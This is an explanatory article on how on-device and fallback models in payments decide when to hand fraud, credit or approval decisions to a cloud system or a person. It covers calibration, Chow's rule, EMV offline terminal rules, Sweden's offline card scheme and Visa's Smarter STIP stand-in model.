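# When an on-device model should hand a financial decision to the cloud or to a person

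## How a small model decides when to hand a case on

Banks, card networks and payment apps leave most routine decisions to software. A model, which is a program trained on past cases, scores a card payment for fraud, a loan applicant for the risk of default, or a transfer for a possible link to a sanctioned person. A rule then turns the score into an action. The model usually runs on a server, but a small enough one can also run on the phone, browser, card or payment terminal where the decision arises. Engineers call this an on-device model, or edge AI.

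An on-device model has less information than a bank's servers and makes more mistakes than a large system or an experienced fraud analyst. Its developers therefore have to choose which cases it may decide itself and which it should pass to a larger system or a person. Passing a case on is called escalation, and the condition that starts it is called a trigger.

### Who can decide

An on-device model can use signals from the phone that a customer may not want to send anywhere, such as how much the phone moves. Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, lists offline use and no usage fee as the benefits of running a model on the phone. It lists compatibility with any device and more advanced capabilities as the benefits of the cloud.

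Speed is a less certain advantage, because "small" models vary widely in size. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found 1,883 models inside iPhone apps, with an average size of 0.45 megabytes. Models that small suit quick, narrow jobs. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes putting two much larger language models, of 614 megabytes and 2.6 gigabytes, into an Android word game. On a Google Pixel 7 Pro, a hint of about 50 tokens (word fragments) took one to two seconds, and a server could often answer sooner.

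The cloud model has more computing power and access to other people's payments, which probably matters more for detecting fraud. A phone holds one customer's history, while a server can count forty cards paying the same unknown merchant within a minute. To use the cloud model, the organisation needs a connection, has to pay for the computing and must take data off the phone. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says that regulated fields such as finance prohibit sensitive data from leaving the device. That is too strong for payments, since the issuer (the bank that issued the card) normally has to receive the details of a payment to approve it. An on-device model can still keep the other data on the phone private, such as location and habits of use.

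A human reviewer, such as a fraud analyst or loan underwriter, can phone the customer or ask for a payslip. But a review takes minutes or days, costs money and is sometimes wrong, and no bank employs enough people to review more than a small fraction of its payments. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia processes more than 20 million payments on an average day and sends customers more than 40,000 warnings through its app, roughly one for every 500 payments (CommBank, 2026). Its analysts approve each new detection rule before the bank uses it, so their judgement affects millions of payments they never look at.

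### Four triggers

- Failure: the model gives no answer, answers too late or produces output that the software cannot read. Example: two seconds after a customer taps "pay", the phone has still not returned a fraud score.
- Uncertainty: the model's probability falls between the levels at which the system would act. Example: a payment scores 5% for fraud, too high to approve without a look and too low to refuse.
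- Anomaly: the input is unlike the data on which the model trained. Example: a loan applicant's whole income comes from a kind of work that no past applicant did.
- Consequence: the action is large or hard to undo, however confident the model is. Example: a customer sends 40,000 euros to a new payee, and the bank calls first although the model puts the chance of fraud at 0.1%.

The easiest trigger to build is the local model's failure to handle a request, and developers can get it ready-made. In Google's software, an app set to prefer the local model sends a request to the cloud when that model is unavailable or does not support the request. A doubtful local answer does not trigger a handoff. Google leaves finer routing to the app's developer.

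Small language models often failed in this plain sense in Oliveira's word game. They wrapped their output in stray formatting in roughly 20–30% of calls, even after the developer forbade it in the instructions, and produced a word of the wrong length 10–15% of the time. These figures come from one developer's observations over five days. Software could detect both faults, so Oliveira took the words from a fixed list, left the model only the hints to write, and supplied stock hints whenever it failed. In finance, software can't check the answer itself so easily, because a fraud score of 2% that should have been 40% still arrives on time and in the right format.

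Detecting uncertainty and detecting anomalies require different methods. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that may abstain, and distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. Ambiguity arises when honest and fraudulent cases look alike to the model, often because the data lack the feature that would tell them apart. More training examples do not solve this problem, but a person or another model with the missing feature can. The best argument for escalating from a phone to a server is that the server may have that feature, so a larger model working from the same few inputs may add little.

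A case is novel when the model has seen few or no comparable ones, perhaps because customers have changed their habits or an attacker has built an input to mislead it. The model can be badly wrong about such a case and still report high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the model runs. Designers can also apply a limit on the amount before the model runs, but a confidence check has to wait for the model's answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" for a choice made before any answer exists and "cascading" for escalation after a weak answer.

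### Calibration, and what coverage costs

Escalating uncertain cases only works if the model's stated probabilities are reliable. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the payments it scores at 10% turn out to be fraud. Small language models tend to be overconfident. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with an average confidence of 68% but got only 49% right.

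The expected calibration error is a common summary of such gaps. It is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. This model's calibration error was 0.182. It rose to 0.332 after quantization to 4 bits, which compresses the model to fit on a small device by storing each weight with fewer bits.

It is less clear how much compression harms confidence in general. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence changed little, in most cases dropping slightly at 4 bits. That small change is not very reassuring, because confidence did not consistently follow accuracy. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that some compressed models often stayed confident on questions they had answered correctly before compression but now got wrong. Yet calibration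 error tended to fall in the same experiments, most of all where the model had collapsed and both accuracy and confidence were near zero.

Some of the measured effect may also be noise. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that rearranging the batch in which six 8-bit models processed their questions changed 57–119% as many answers as compression had. A bank would do well to measure both calibration and accuracy on the compressed model, using its own cases and the phones its customers own.

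Fraud models, most of which are not language models, are often miscalibrated for another reason. Fraud is rare, so developers commonly rebalance the training data by discarding honest cases or adding fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a developer discards honest payments until the two kinds are equally common. This multiplies the odds of fraud by 999, so a payment with nothing unusual about it, whose true probability of fraud is 0.1%, now scores 50%.

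*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique that adds synthetic rare cases, finds that none of 71 empirical studies reported a calibration measure. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) attributes the worst damage to discarding honest cases at random. It describes the synthetic technique's harm as small and usually worth the gain in telling the classes apart. The review casts more doubt on that gain, and cites work in which moving the threshold (the score at which the action changes) achieved the same balance without changing the probabilities.

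Coverage is the share of cases that the model settles by itself. Handing on the least confident cases lowers coverage and should lower the error rate on the cases kept. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual plot of this, with the error rate against the share of cases handed on. If a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, its error rate is 5%. If the 200 least confident cases contain 30 of the errors, handing them on leaves 20 errors in 800 cases, a rate of 2.5%. If the model's confidence scores are unrelated to its errors, those 200 cases contain about 10 errors, and the reviewers' work on them leaves the model's error rate at about 5%.

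For this purpose, the model only has to rank its cases so that wrong answers fall towards the bottom. The curve will look the same even if the model's probabilities are all too high. Calibration becomes essential once somebody wants to set the threshold from costs in euros.

### Chow's rule and a 200-euro payment

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for when to hand a case on in 1970. In its simplest version, a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and handing a case on carries a smaller penalty, c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes: the model decides automatically if the probability of one class is below c or above 1 − c, and hands the case on if the probability is in between. If c is 0.2, the model decides cases below 20% or above 80% itself. It treats a case at 88% the same as one at 96%, so calibration errors matter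 mainly when they move a case across a threshold.

A missed fraud and a false block (a legitimate payment refused by mistake) do not cost the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general form, in which each combination of true class and action, including review, has its own cost. The model should take the action with the lowest expected cost, so it should escalate when review, including the cost of the reviewer's own errors, has a lower expected cost than any automatic action.

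Suppose, with illustrative figures throughout, that a 200-euro payment has probability p of being fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, so the expected cost of approval is 200p euros. Refusing an honest customer costs 10 euros in lost business and complaints, so the expected cost of refusal is 10(1 − p) euros. A review costs 3 euros.

If the reviewer never errs, review beats approval when 200p > 3 (p above 1.5%) and beats refusal when 10(1 − p) > 3 (p below 70%). The reviewer should therefore see every case with p between 1.5% and 70%.

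Now let the reviewer catch 55% of frauds and wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. Reviewing an honest payment costs 3 + 0.03 × 10 = 3.3 euros. Reviewing a fraud costs 3 + 0.45 × 200 = 93 euros, because 45% of frauds still get through. The expected cost of review is therefore

3.3(1 − p) + 93p = 3.3 + 89.7p.

Review beats approval when 200p > 3.3 + 89.7p, or p > 3.3/110.3, which is about 3.0%. It beats refusal when 10 − 10p > 3.3 + 89.7p, or p < 6.7/99.7, which is about 6.7%. The band where review beats both has shrunk from 1.5%–70% to 3.0%–6.7%.

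| Fraud probability | Approve | Refuse | Review, no errors | Review, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €2.00 | €9.90 | €3.00 | €4.20 |
| 2% | €4.00 | €9.80 | €3.00 | €5.09 |
| 5% | €10.00 | €9.50 | €3.00 | €7.79 |
| 10% | €20.00 | €9.00 | €3.00 | €12.27 |
| 80% | €160.00 | €2.00 | €3.00 | €75.06 |

At 10%, the fallible reviewer is more expensive than a flat refusal because the reviewer would approve nearly half of the frauds. With the other figures unchanged, a reviewer who caught fewer than about 35% of frauds should be sent no payments at all, since either approval or refusal would be cheaper at every value of p. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every level of p. If blatant frauds are easier to catch than subtle ones, the upper end of the band moves back up.

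The amount also matters, and the consequence trigger is partly an application of Chow's rule. On a transfer of 40,000 euros, a fraud probability of 0.1% means an expected loss of 40 euros, far more than the 3 euros a review costs. A fixed limit on the amount is cruder than the formula, but it still works when the model's p is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes. For payments, that would mean tuning the approval and refusal thresholds independently.

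Bank of Ireland's figures suggest that expensive reviews have to be rare. The bank used AI to score one billion card transactions in 2025, and the score determined whether a payment went ahead or needed further verification. It reports preventing 9.7 million euros in potential customer losses (Bank of Ireland, 2026), or about one cent per transaction. If each review cost 3 euros, the whole saving would pay for about 3.2 million reviews, or one for every 300 or so payments. Most further checks must therefore cost much less than a person's time.

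### When nobody answers

Escalation can fail because the connection drops, the cloud model times out, or the reviewers have gone home. The system then takes its default action, and it is said to fail open if it lets the case through and fail closed if it stops it. Fallback is the wider term for any automatic switch to another decider or to a default action, and the switch can be from the device to the cloud or from the cloud to the device. One of Google's settings uses the cloud model unless the phone is offline, in which case it uses the phone's model. Another allows only the phone's model and returns an error if that model cannot run, so the app has to supply the default action.

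In the 200-euro example, approving and refusing without a review cost the same when 200p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. Failing open is therefore cheaper if fewer than one in 21 of the payments whose check failed are frauds. Fraud is much rarer than that among ordinary payments, but it may be more common among those whose check failed, because a fraudster who discovers that timeouts lead to approval has a reason to cause them. Designers can also choose an option between approving and refusing, such as approving up to a small amount or asking for another proof of identity.

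Failing closed also harms some customers. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Abi Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes Boxer, a fraud check that asked people to prove they had their payment card by scanning it with their phone's camera. Models on the phone read the card number, and anyone whose phone could not read it failed the check. Between July 2019 and November 2020, 44.61% of the 329,272 Android devices in the study processed less than one camera frame per second. Scans succeeded for 31.87% of users on those devices, compared with 68.72% on Android devices that processed at least two frames per second and 88.60% on iPhones.

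The problem barely showed in the overall average because slow Android phones made up only 4.19% of all devices measured. Their owners risked being refused for having a cheap phone, which isn't evidence of fraud. The researchers built a replacement, Daredevil, that cut the number of devices running below one frame per second to about a tenth. The study covers about 5.1 million devices and 496 apps across both systems, so it is unusually good evidence of how an on-device fraud check performs in real use, though the phones are now old.

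### What is publicly documented

No named bank appears to have published a detailed account of a fraud, credit or compliance model running on its customers' devices, with figures for its errors or how often it escalates cases.

Apple, which is not a bank, gives the clearest account from a company in the payment chain. According to its December 2025 privacy notice, when a user pays online or in an app with a card that has "enhanced fraud prevention", the phone evaluates information about the user's account, device and, if the user allows it, location. The phone sends Apple only the result, not the underlying data. Apple combines that result with information on its servers and may share the resulting assessment with the card network. So the phone contributes to the assessment but doesn't decide whether the payment goes through. The work is divided the same way in shops. According to Apple's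 security overview, the phone checks the owner's face, fingerprint or passcode, and the bank, issuer or network can verify a one-time security code before approving the payment.

AntTech's *Ant Group's Edge‑Cloud Collaborative Risk Control* describes a more ambitious system at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay. The system has payment-risk models on the phone, on nearby servers and in the cloud, and a scheduler that weighs cost against value to choose where each check runs. This source, a republished summary of a 2023 conference talk, is weak and gives no performance figures. *TitAnt* (2019) describes an Alipay system in more detail, but that system runs on servers. When a user creates a payment, Alipay's server queries a model server, which can interrupt the payment.

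Fraud software on a phone may rely on a model that runs elsewhere. With Alibaba Cloud's *Device fraud detection*, software inside the app obtains a token for the device, and a remote service returns the risk score. Starling, a British bank, offers customers an AI tool that examines images and text for signs of a scam, and American Banker's *Starling rolls out new AI scam advisor tool* reports that it runs on Google Cloud.

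Broader sources also give little evidence of on-device models in finance. Hu and colleagues found on-device models in 334 of 2,907 iPhone apps in 2022, mostly for reading text and recognising objects or faces, and finance was not among the five largest categories. The large deployments described in the survey *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (2025) are in shopping, livestreaming and personal assistants. *Edge AI Emerges as Critical Infrastructure for Real-Time Finance*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS, says cash machines, payment terminals and branch servers will need local models, but it names several chipmakers and no bank that runs one. Banks have good reason not to describe their fraud controls, since publishing them makes them easier to evade, so some may well use on-device models that they have never disclosed.

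## Chip cards and payment terminals that decide without a connection

A chip card can approve a purchase without contacting the bank that issued it. The card and the shop's terminal make the decision using fixed rules and a few numbers that the issuer and the card network chose in advance. Neither device needs a learned model. The rules are part of EMV, a standard from the 1990s for chip cards, payment terminals and cash machines, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. EMV's fallback logic is public down to the individual bits, while banks don't disclose their fraud models in that detail.

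Normally the terminal sends a payment's details to the acquirer (the company that handles card payments for the shop), which forwards them to the issuer for approval. EMV calls this going online. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out how a terminal chooses which payments must go online and what it does when it has no connection.

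### Three checks on the terminal

The simplest check compares the payment with the floor limit, the amount at which a payment has to go online. To stop a cashier from splitting a large sale into small ones, the terminal may keep a short log of approved payments and add the latest one on the same card to the new amount. With a floor limit of 100 euros, a payment of 60 euros followed by one of 50 counts as 110 and exceeds the limit. The check is easy to get round because the terminal adds only the most recent entry, so three payments of 45 euros would pass.

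The terminal also picks some payments below the floor limit at random and marks them for online approval. It is more likely to pick larger payments.

A third check counts how many payments in a row the card has made offline. The chip numbers each payment and stores the number of the last one that went online, so the terminal can find the count by subtraction. The issuer can set two limits on the card, such as 5 and 10. With these limits, the terminal should try to reach the issuer from the sixth offline payment in a row, but if it can't, the card may still be used offline up to the tenth. From the eleventh, the issuer may prefer that the payment be refused if the terminal can't connect. A successful online approval restarts the count.

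If the card has these limits but does not supply its counters, or supplies impossible values, the terminal records both limits as exceeded. If the card has no such limits, the terminal skips the check.

### From result bits to a decision

The terminal writes what it finds into a string of 40 bits, most of which stand for one condition each. A 1 means that the condition occurred: the amount reached the floor limit, say, or the card has expired. The bits themselves decide nothing. The issuer stores up to three "action codes" on the card, the acquirer can store three more in the terminal, and all six have the same layout as the results. The terminal compares them in order:

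1. Denial codes. If a 1 in the results meets a 1 in the same position of either party's code, the terminal refuses the payment without trying to connect.
2. Online codes. A match means that the terminal must seek the issuer's approval. Without a match, it proposes to approve the payment offline.
3. Default codes. The terminal turns to these if it wanted the issuer's approval but could not connect. A match means refusal. Without one, the terminal may approve the payment offline.

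A match with either the issuer's or the acquirer's code is enough to trigger the action, so the more cautious of the two prevails at each step. EMV's default codes apply when the terminal can't go online, and they let the issuer and acquirer have it approve the transaction under some conditions and decline it under others.

Visa (2017) published the minimum codes that terminals in American shops must use for its cards. Five of the bits concern the checks described above and a related option for the shop:

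| Condition | Seek online approval? | Refuse if there is no connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at or above the floor limit | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit on consecutive offline payments exceeded | Yes | No |
| Upper limit on consecutive offline payments exceeded | Yes | Yes |
| Payment selected at random | Yes | No |
| Shop asked for online approval | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a terminal with these codes and a floor limit of 100 euros loses its connection. It can still accept a 70-euro payment that it selected at random, because random selection is no reason for suspicion, but it refuses a 120-euro payment because the amount exceeds the limit. The issuer's codes on the card may add reasons to refuse.

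If the card has no online or default code, the terminal assumes one of all 1s, so it sends the payment online if it has recorded any problem, and refuses it if there is no connection. A missing terminal code counts as all 0s and adds no protection. EMVCo therefore strongly recommends that acquirers set the terminal's online and default codes to cover at least failed or missing authentication of the card. Otherwise a counterfeiter could make a card whose own codes were all 0s, and terminals would approve all its payments offline.

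The terminal's decision is a proposal that the chip can accept or replace with a stricter one. The terminal requests one of three cryptograms, which are short codes that the chip computes with a secret key. One approves the payment offline, one asks for online approval and one refuses the payment. If the terminal requests offline approval, the chip can return any of the three. If it requests online approval, the chip can return that cryptogram or a refusal. If it requests a refusal, the chip can only return a refusal.

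A payment can therefore go through offline only if both the chip and the terminal approve it. The standard lets the issuer choose how the chip decides, and the terminal receives only the result.

### Why check payments at random?

For random selection, the card network sets a target percentage, a maximum percentage and a threshold amount below the floor limit. Payments below the threshold all have the target percentage as their chance of selection. From the threshold up to the floor limit, the chance rises in a straight line:

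chance = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

Take a floor limit of 100 euros, a threshold of 40, a target of 20% and a maximum of 50%. A payment of 70 euros lies halfway between the threshold and the floor limit, because (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.5. Its chance of going online is therefore 20% + 30% × 0.5 = 35%. The terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the payment if the number is 35 or lower. (Strictly speaking, that makes the chance 35 in 99, or 35.4%.)

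A thief who knows a fixed limit can stay just below it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card in one shop after another, and the issuer has blocked the card, so the first payment that goes online will be refused. With only a floor limit of 100 euros, the thief can spend 99 euros in every shop without any payment going online. If the terminals send a flat 20% of payments online, the thief makes four purchases on average before the first refusal, worth 396 euros in total. With the rising scale, a payment of 99 euros has an almost 50% chance of going online, and the average total falls to about 101 euros.

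The thief would now do best with 40-euro purchases, which bring in 160 euros on average. That is less than half of what 99-euro purchases yield under the flat 20%.

The limit on consecutive offline payments would also stop this thief eventually, but the terminal reads the counters from the card, and a counterfeit chip might supply false ones. For random selection, the terminal generates the number itself, so the card can't influence the result. EMVCo's broader reason for regularly sending some payments online is that some threats may be undetectable offline.

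Random selection fits none of the four triggers for escalation described earlier (failure, uncertainty, anomaly and consequence), because a payment can be picked without anything about it looking doubtful. EMVCo mentions only protection against fraud, but the results can also be used to estimate how many offline approvals issuers would have refused. If issuers refuse 2% of the randomly selected payments of a certain size, they would probably have refused about 2% of the similar ones that terminals approved offline. An organisation that escalates only the cases its system flags as doubtful can't make that estimate, because it never learns what happened in the others.

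The method does need a connection. During an outage, terminals with Visa's codes go on selecting payments at random and then let them through.

### American terminals with a floor limit of zero

Visa's American configuration sets the floor limit to zero. Every payment meets or exceeds that limit, so the terminal always sets the floor-limit bit. The online action code then makes the terminal send the payment to the issuer, and the default action code makes it decline the payment if it can't connect. Visa notes that acquirers can make an offline-capable terminal online-only just by setting the floor limit and action codes this way.

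Visa's case for leaving out offline approval was mostly practical. American shops already had fast and reliable connections for magnetic-stripe cards, which always went online. Omitting it made terminals simpler to test and spared their operators the work of managing the cryptographic keys that offline authentication requires. Most American cards did not support offline approval anyway. Terminals without it are at a disadvantage only when the network fails.

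### Sweden since July 2026

Sweden has moved in the other direction, for civil defence. Its central bank, the Riksbank, is responsible for keeping payments possible in a crisis or a war, and Swedes use little cash. Many shops' emergency plans are also weaker than they look. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), small businesses most often name cash and Swish, a Swedish payment app that itself needs an internet connection, as their fallback if the regular internet connection fails.

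In October 2025 the Riksbank reached an agreement with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers to expand offline card payments, and the scheme started on 1 July 2026. It covers data communication disruptions lasting up to seven days. According to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), customers can buy essential goods, such as food, medicines and fuel at staffed petrol stations. They have to insert a physical card and enter the PIN, and contactless payment does not work offline. The Riksbank has asked households to keep their cards and PINs at hand.

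The Riksbank's memo *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out what each party agreed to aim for. Card networks were to allow a floor limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about 200 euros) per payment in shops that sell essential goods. The networks identify these shops by the category code of the business, not by what is in the basket, so customers could presumably buy non-essential goods there too.

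The memo also calls for the card's chip to hold a cumulative limit on a customer's total offline spending. The limit should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases, and it resets at the card's next online approval. The memo gives no figure in kronor because each bank agrees on its limit with the Riksbank. If the limit were 3,000 kronor, a customer who spent 1,200 offline on Monday and 1,500 on Wednesday would have 300 left until the next online approval.

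A cap on the total amount controls the bank's losses better than a cap on the number of payments, since five offline payments might be five coffees or five purchases of 2,000 kronor. The total matters because the chip can't check the customer's bank balance, so every offline approval is in effect a small loan. The scheme therefore excludes customers who aren't eligible for overdrafts, the largest group being people under 18.

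During an outage, the chip also cannot check whether the owner has reported the card stolen. A thief who has the card and its PIN could spend up to the cumulative limit. The memo therefore asks retailers to set their terminals to try online approval first for every payment, so that offline approval remains an emergency measure.

### What has happened in real outages

The Riksbank does not appear to have published figures on offline payments since the scheme began, so the early evidence comes from neighbouring countries and mostly from Mastercard. Mastercard already supports offline payments in Denmark, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. When a severe storm hit Latvia in August 2026, card payments continued in shops that had emergency generators to power their terminals, according to Südostschweiz's *Mastercard ermöglicht ab 2027 Kartenzahlung auch bei Netzausfällen* (2026).

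IT Finanzmagazin's *Bezahlen beim Stromausfall* (2026) reports that numerous payments went through during a technical failure in Denmark in spring 2026, even though the connection to the central payment system was down. This was probably the 21 May failure at Nets, which processes Danish card payments. B.T.'s *Netværksfejl førte til omfattende nedbrud hos Nets* (2026) reports that most card payments failed that day and that the problems lasted for hours. Neither article gives a count, and both could be right, because "numerous" payments may still be a small share of a country's total.

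According to Nets's preliminary account, the backlog of transactions put an unusually heavy load on the network when the connection was due to come back, and the full restart that followed prolonged the problems. Offline approvals create a backlog by design, because each terminal stores its payments and sends them later. Swedish shops are supposed to be able to store up to seven days' worth of payments.

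A second Danish failure shows the limits of a fallback that starts only when the connection is lost. B.T.'s *Fejl hos Nets afviste kortbetalinger fredag eftermiddag* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, a configuration change at Nets led to the refusal of a large share of card payments for about 20 minutes. The terminals apparently received mistaken refusals from a system that was still running. EMV's default codes don't protect against this, because they apply when a terminal can't complete a payment online.

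Mastercard is nevertheless extending the approach to the rest of Europe. All new Mastercard cards there must support offline payments from February 2027, and all newly installed or replaced terminals must do so from May 2027. Customers will be able to spend up to 200 euros per payment with chip and PIN, though each bank sets its own limit. Mastercard expects the changeover to take three to five years. Swiss banks and retailers are preparing a voluntary offline payment scheme for essential goods, according to Inside IT's *Schweizer Detailhandel führt Offline-Kartenzahlungen ein* (2026).

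### Who bears the loss

Under the Swedish agreement, the issuer carries the risk of an offline payment up to the floor limit, so a grocer who follows the rules should get the money even if the customer's account is empty.

Elsewhere, the loss often falls on the merchant. Adyen's *Offline payments*, a guide from a Dutch payment processor, tells merchants that they are "fully liable" for failed payments, chargebacks (payments the bank reverses after a customer disputes them) and disputes when they accept cards offline. The guide notes that some card schemes' requirements override a merchant's offline settings, and cites the German girocard, for which settlement is guaranteed. Adyen is also an acquirer in the Swedish agreement, whose rules are presumably another exception, but a merchant would want to see that in the contract.

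Adyen offers merchants two kinds of offline payment. With offline EMV, the terminal checks the PIN against the chip, and the card approves or refuses the payment. With "store and forward", the terminal accepts the payment without these checks and sends it to the issuer for approval once the connection returns, by which time the customer has usually left with the goods. If a merchant has enabled both, the terminal tries offline EMV first.

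Store and forward limits the amount of each payment and the number of payments a terminal may store. It works if the shop loses its internet connection, but not if Adyen's platform goes down. When a phone or tablet serves as the till, Adyen's software tries to connect for 10 seconds before it switches to offline mode. If the connection drops after the software has read the card, the software does not switch and the payment times out.

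Visa describes a similar arrangement for American shops, which it calls deferred authorization. The terminal records an offline refusal, the merchant hands over the goods anyway, and the terminal requests approval later. If the issuer then refuses, perhaps because the account has too little money, the merchant bears the loss.

Taking that risk is often sensible. Adyen reports that issuers eventually approve about 95% of store-and-forward payments in some industries, and several percentage points more in others. Suppose a shop buys goods for 70 euros and sells them for 100. If it turns the customer away, it loses a possible profit of 30 euros. If it accepts such payments and one in 20 fails, it makes an average of 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 70 = 25 euros per sale. Accepting is better than refusing as long as fewer than 30% of the payments fail.

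Thieves may exploit an outage, especially in a shop whose goods are easy to resell. Visa advises merchants to watch how often the same card is used and the total spent on it.

An issuer, by contrast, earns a small fee on the same payment if all goes well and can lose the full 100 euros if it doesn't, so it can tolerate far fewer failures. The best default action therefore depends on who pays for the mistakes. Sweden's banks accepted the risk as part of a national emergency plan, and the cumulative limit keeps the risk on each card small.

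### What a learned model could add

Fixed rules treat all payments of 70 euros much alike. The terminal's three checks do not distinguish between groceries at a shop the customer visits every Friday and perfume in a town where the customer has never been. An issuer can give some cards lower limits than others, but it must set those limits before the outage.

A learned model on the card or terminal could combine several weak signs, such as the type of shop, the hour and the customer's recent purchases, into a probability of fraud. The device could then apply Chow's rule to that probability instead of using a single limit on the amount. It might refuse a perfume purchase and approve a grocery purchase, or save its one attempt at a slow connection for the payment that most needs it. The device would still lack the customer's current balance and any recent report of theft.

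The EMV standard already allows an on-device model, because it lets issuers choose how the chip assesses risk. The chip can only agree with the terminal's decision or return a stricter one. A bad model on the chip could refuse honest customers, but it could not approve a payment that the terminal's rules had declined.

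## Visa's model for approving payments when a bank is offline

Terminals use their default codes when they have no connection. Often, though, the terminal connects normally but the issuer doesn't respond because its computers have crashed or are down for maintenance. The card network, which carries the request from the acquirer to the issuer, then approves or declines the payment on the issuer's behalf. Visa calls this stand-in processing. It runs on Visa's servers rather than on a device, but the problem is similar to that of on-device AI because a system with less information has to decide when a better-informed one is unavailable.

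According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, every issuer on Visa's network has this backup, which is as old as the network and answers within milliseconds. Traditionally, it applies fixed rules that the issuer chose, such as a limit on the number of payments.

Visa's paper *Smarter STIP* describes the weaknesses of these rules. They apply equally to all cards whose numbers begin with the same issuer code, so a customer with years of regular habits is treated the same as a new one. Issuers also set them cautiously. Visa puts the approval rate at 67% under the rules, compared with 93% when issuers decide for themselves. It counts about 101 million payments a year during outages. If those averages hold for all of them, the rules decline at least 26 million payments that the issuers would have approved.

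Some rules approve no payments during an outage. On 15 February 2019, a Canadian company that processes payments for issuers was offline for eight hours, and all 600,000 payments in that time failed. Issuers would normally have approved about 558,000 of them. A month earlier, during a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank, the approval rate was 49%.

### Learning to imitate the issuer

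In October 2020 Visa launched Smarter STIP, which replaces the fixed rules with a recurrent neural network. This type of network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier items. Engineers had used it mostly for text. Visa treats the payments on one account as the sequence, and the network predicts whether the issuer would approve the next one. It has 2.9 million parameters and learned from billions of payments over six months, with separate versions for six regions.

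The network is not designed to detect fraud. Visa attributes only a small portion of refusals to suspected fraud, and most have other causes, such as an activity limit or too little money in the account. A perfect fraud detector would therefore approve many payments that the issuer would refuse, such as purchases by honest customers who don't have enough money in their accounts.

Imitating the issuer's decisions also solves a problem with the training data. Outage payments are scarce and lack the issuer's decision, so a model can't learn from them. Visa instead trains on ordinary payments, which all include that decision, and uses the model during outages.

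The same method would work for any fallback, as long as the system or person that normally decides is available most of the time. A payment app could record its server's decisions and train an on-device model to predict them. The model could fit on a phone, since a network like Visa's takes up about 12 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

### What a 95% match means

Visa reports that the model matches the issuer's decision more than 95% of the time. The footnotes to its launch statement, Visa (2020), attribute the figure to a simulation on payments from the last quarter of 2019, when issuers were answering normally.

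Issuers approve 93% of payments, so a program that approved everything would match their decisions about 93% of the time. Visa found that the model's approval rate was within 1% of the issuers' on average. If the two rates were equal, a 95% match would mean 50 disagreements in every 1,000 payments. The model would approve 25 of the 70 payments the issuer would refuse, and refuse 25 of the 930 the issuer would approve.

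| Method | Refused, though the issuer would approve | Approved, though the issuer would refuse | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, best case | 260 | 0 | 74% |
| Smarter STIP | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 70 | 93% |

The model is a large improvement on the rules, making less than a tenth as many mistaken refusals. But it approves 25 of the 70 payments that the issuer would have stopped.

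The cost of those 25 depends on which payments they are. If the account was short of money, the bank has made a small loan and will probably get it back. If a thief had the card, the money is probably gone. The match rate also gives equal weight to a coffee and a laptop, and a bank's decisions are presumably hardest to predict when a payment is unusual.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 payments are routine ones of 20 euros, and the model's decision differs from the issuer's on 9 of them. The other 100 are unusual payments of 500 euros, and the decisions differ on 41. The match rate is still 95%, but the mismatches account for 20,680 of the 68,000 euros spent, or about 30%. Visa does not appear to have published match rates by payment size or by reason for refusal, and an issuer would need both to set a sensible limit.

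Visa reports that during a real outage at the Swiss bank UBS, approval rates were more than 30% higher for online and other remote purchases, and 20% higher for purchases in person, than with stand-in processing at the bank before October 2020. That probably spared many customers a needless refusal. But approving everything would have raised the rates even further, so Visa would have to report the losses on the additional approvals to show that they were good ones. Its claim at launch of up to 50% fewer refusals comes from an internal analysis of a single American issuer.

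Visa still offered the service in November 2026. The 95% figure on its product page is still based on the simulation of payments from late 2019, so after six years of use there is no public accuracy figure from real outages.

Stand-in processing remains in regular use. Marqeta is an American company that processes card payments for issuers. Its incident report, *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026), describes about an hour on 26 August 2026 when Visa's stand-in service decided payments that Marqeta would normally have decided. Marqeta suspected a fault in the connection between the two companies.

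### What the model cannot know

Visa sees a customer's card payments but not salary deposits or rent transfers, so its model can only estimate the account balance from spending patterns and earlier refusals. This is a serious gap because a low balance is one of the most common reasons for refusing a payment.

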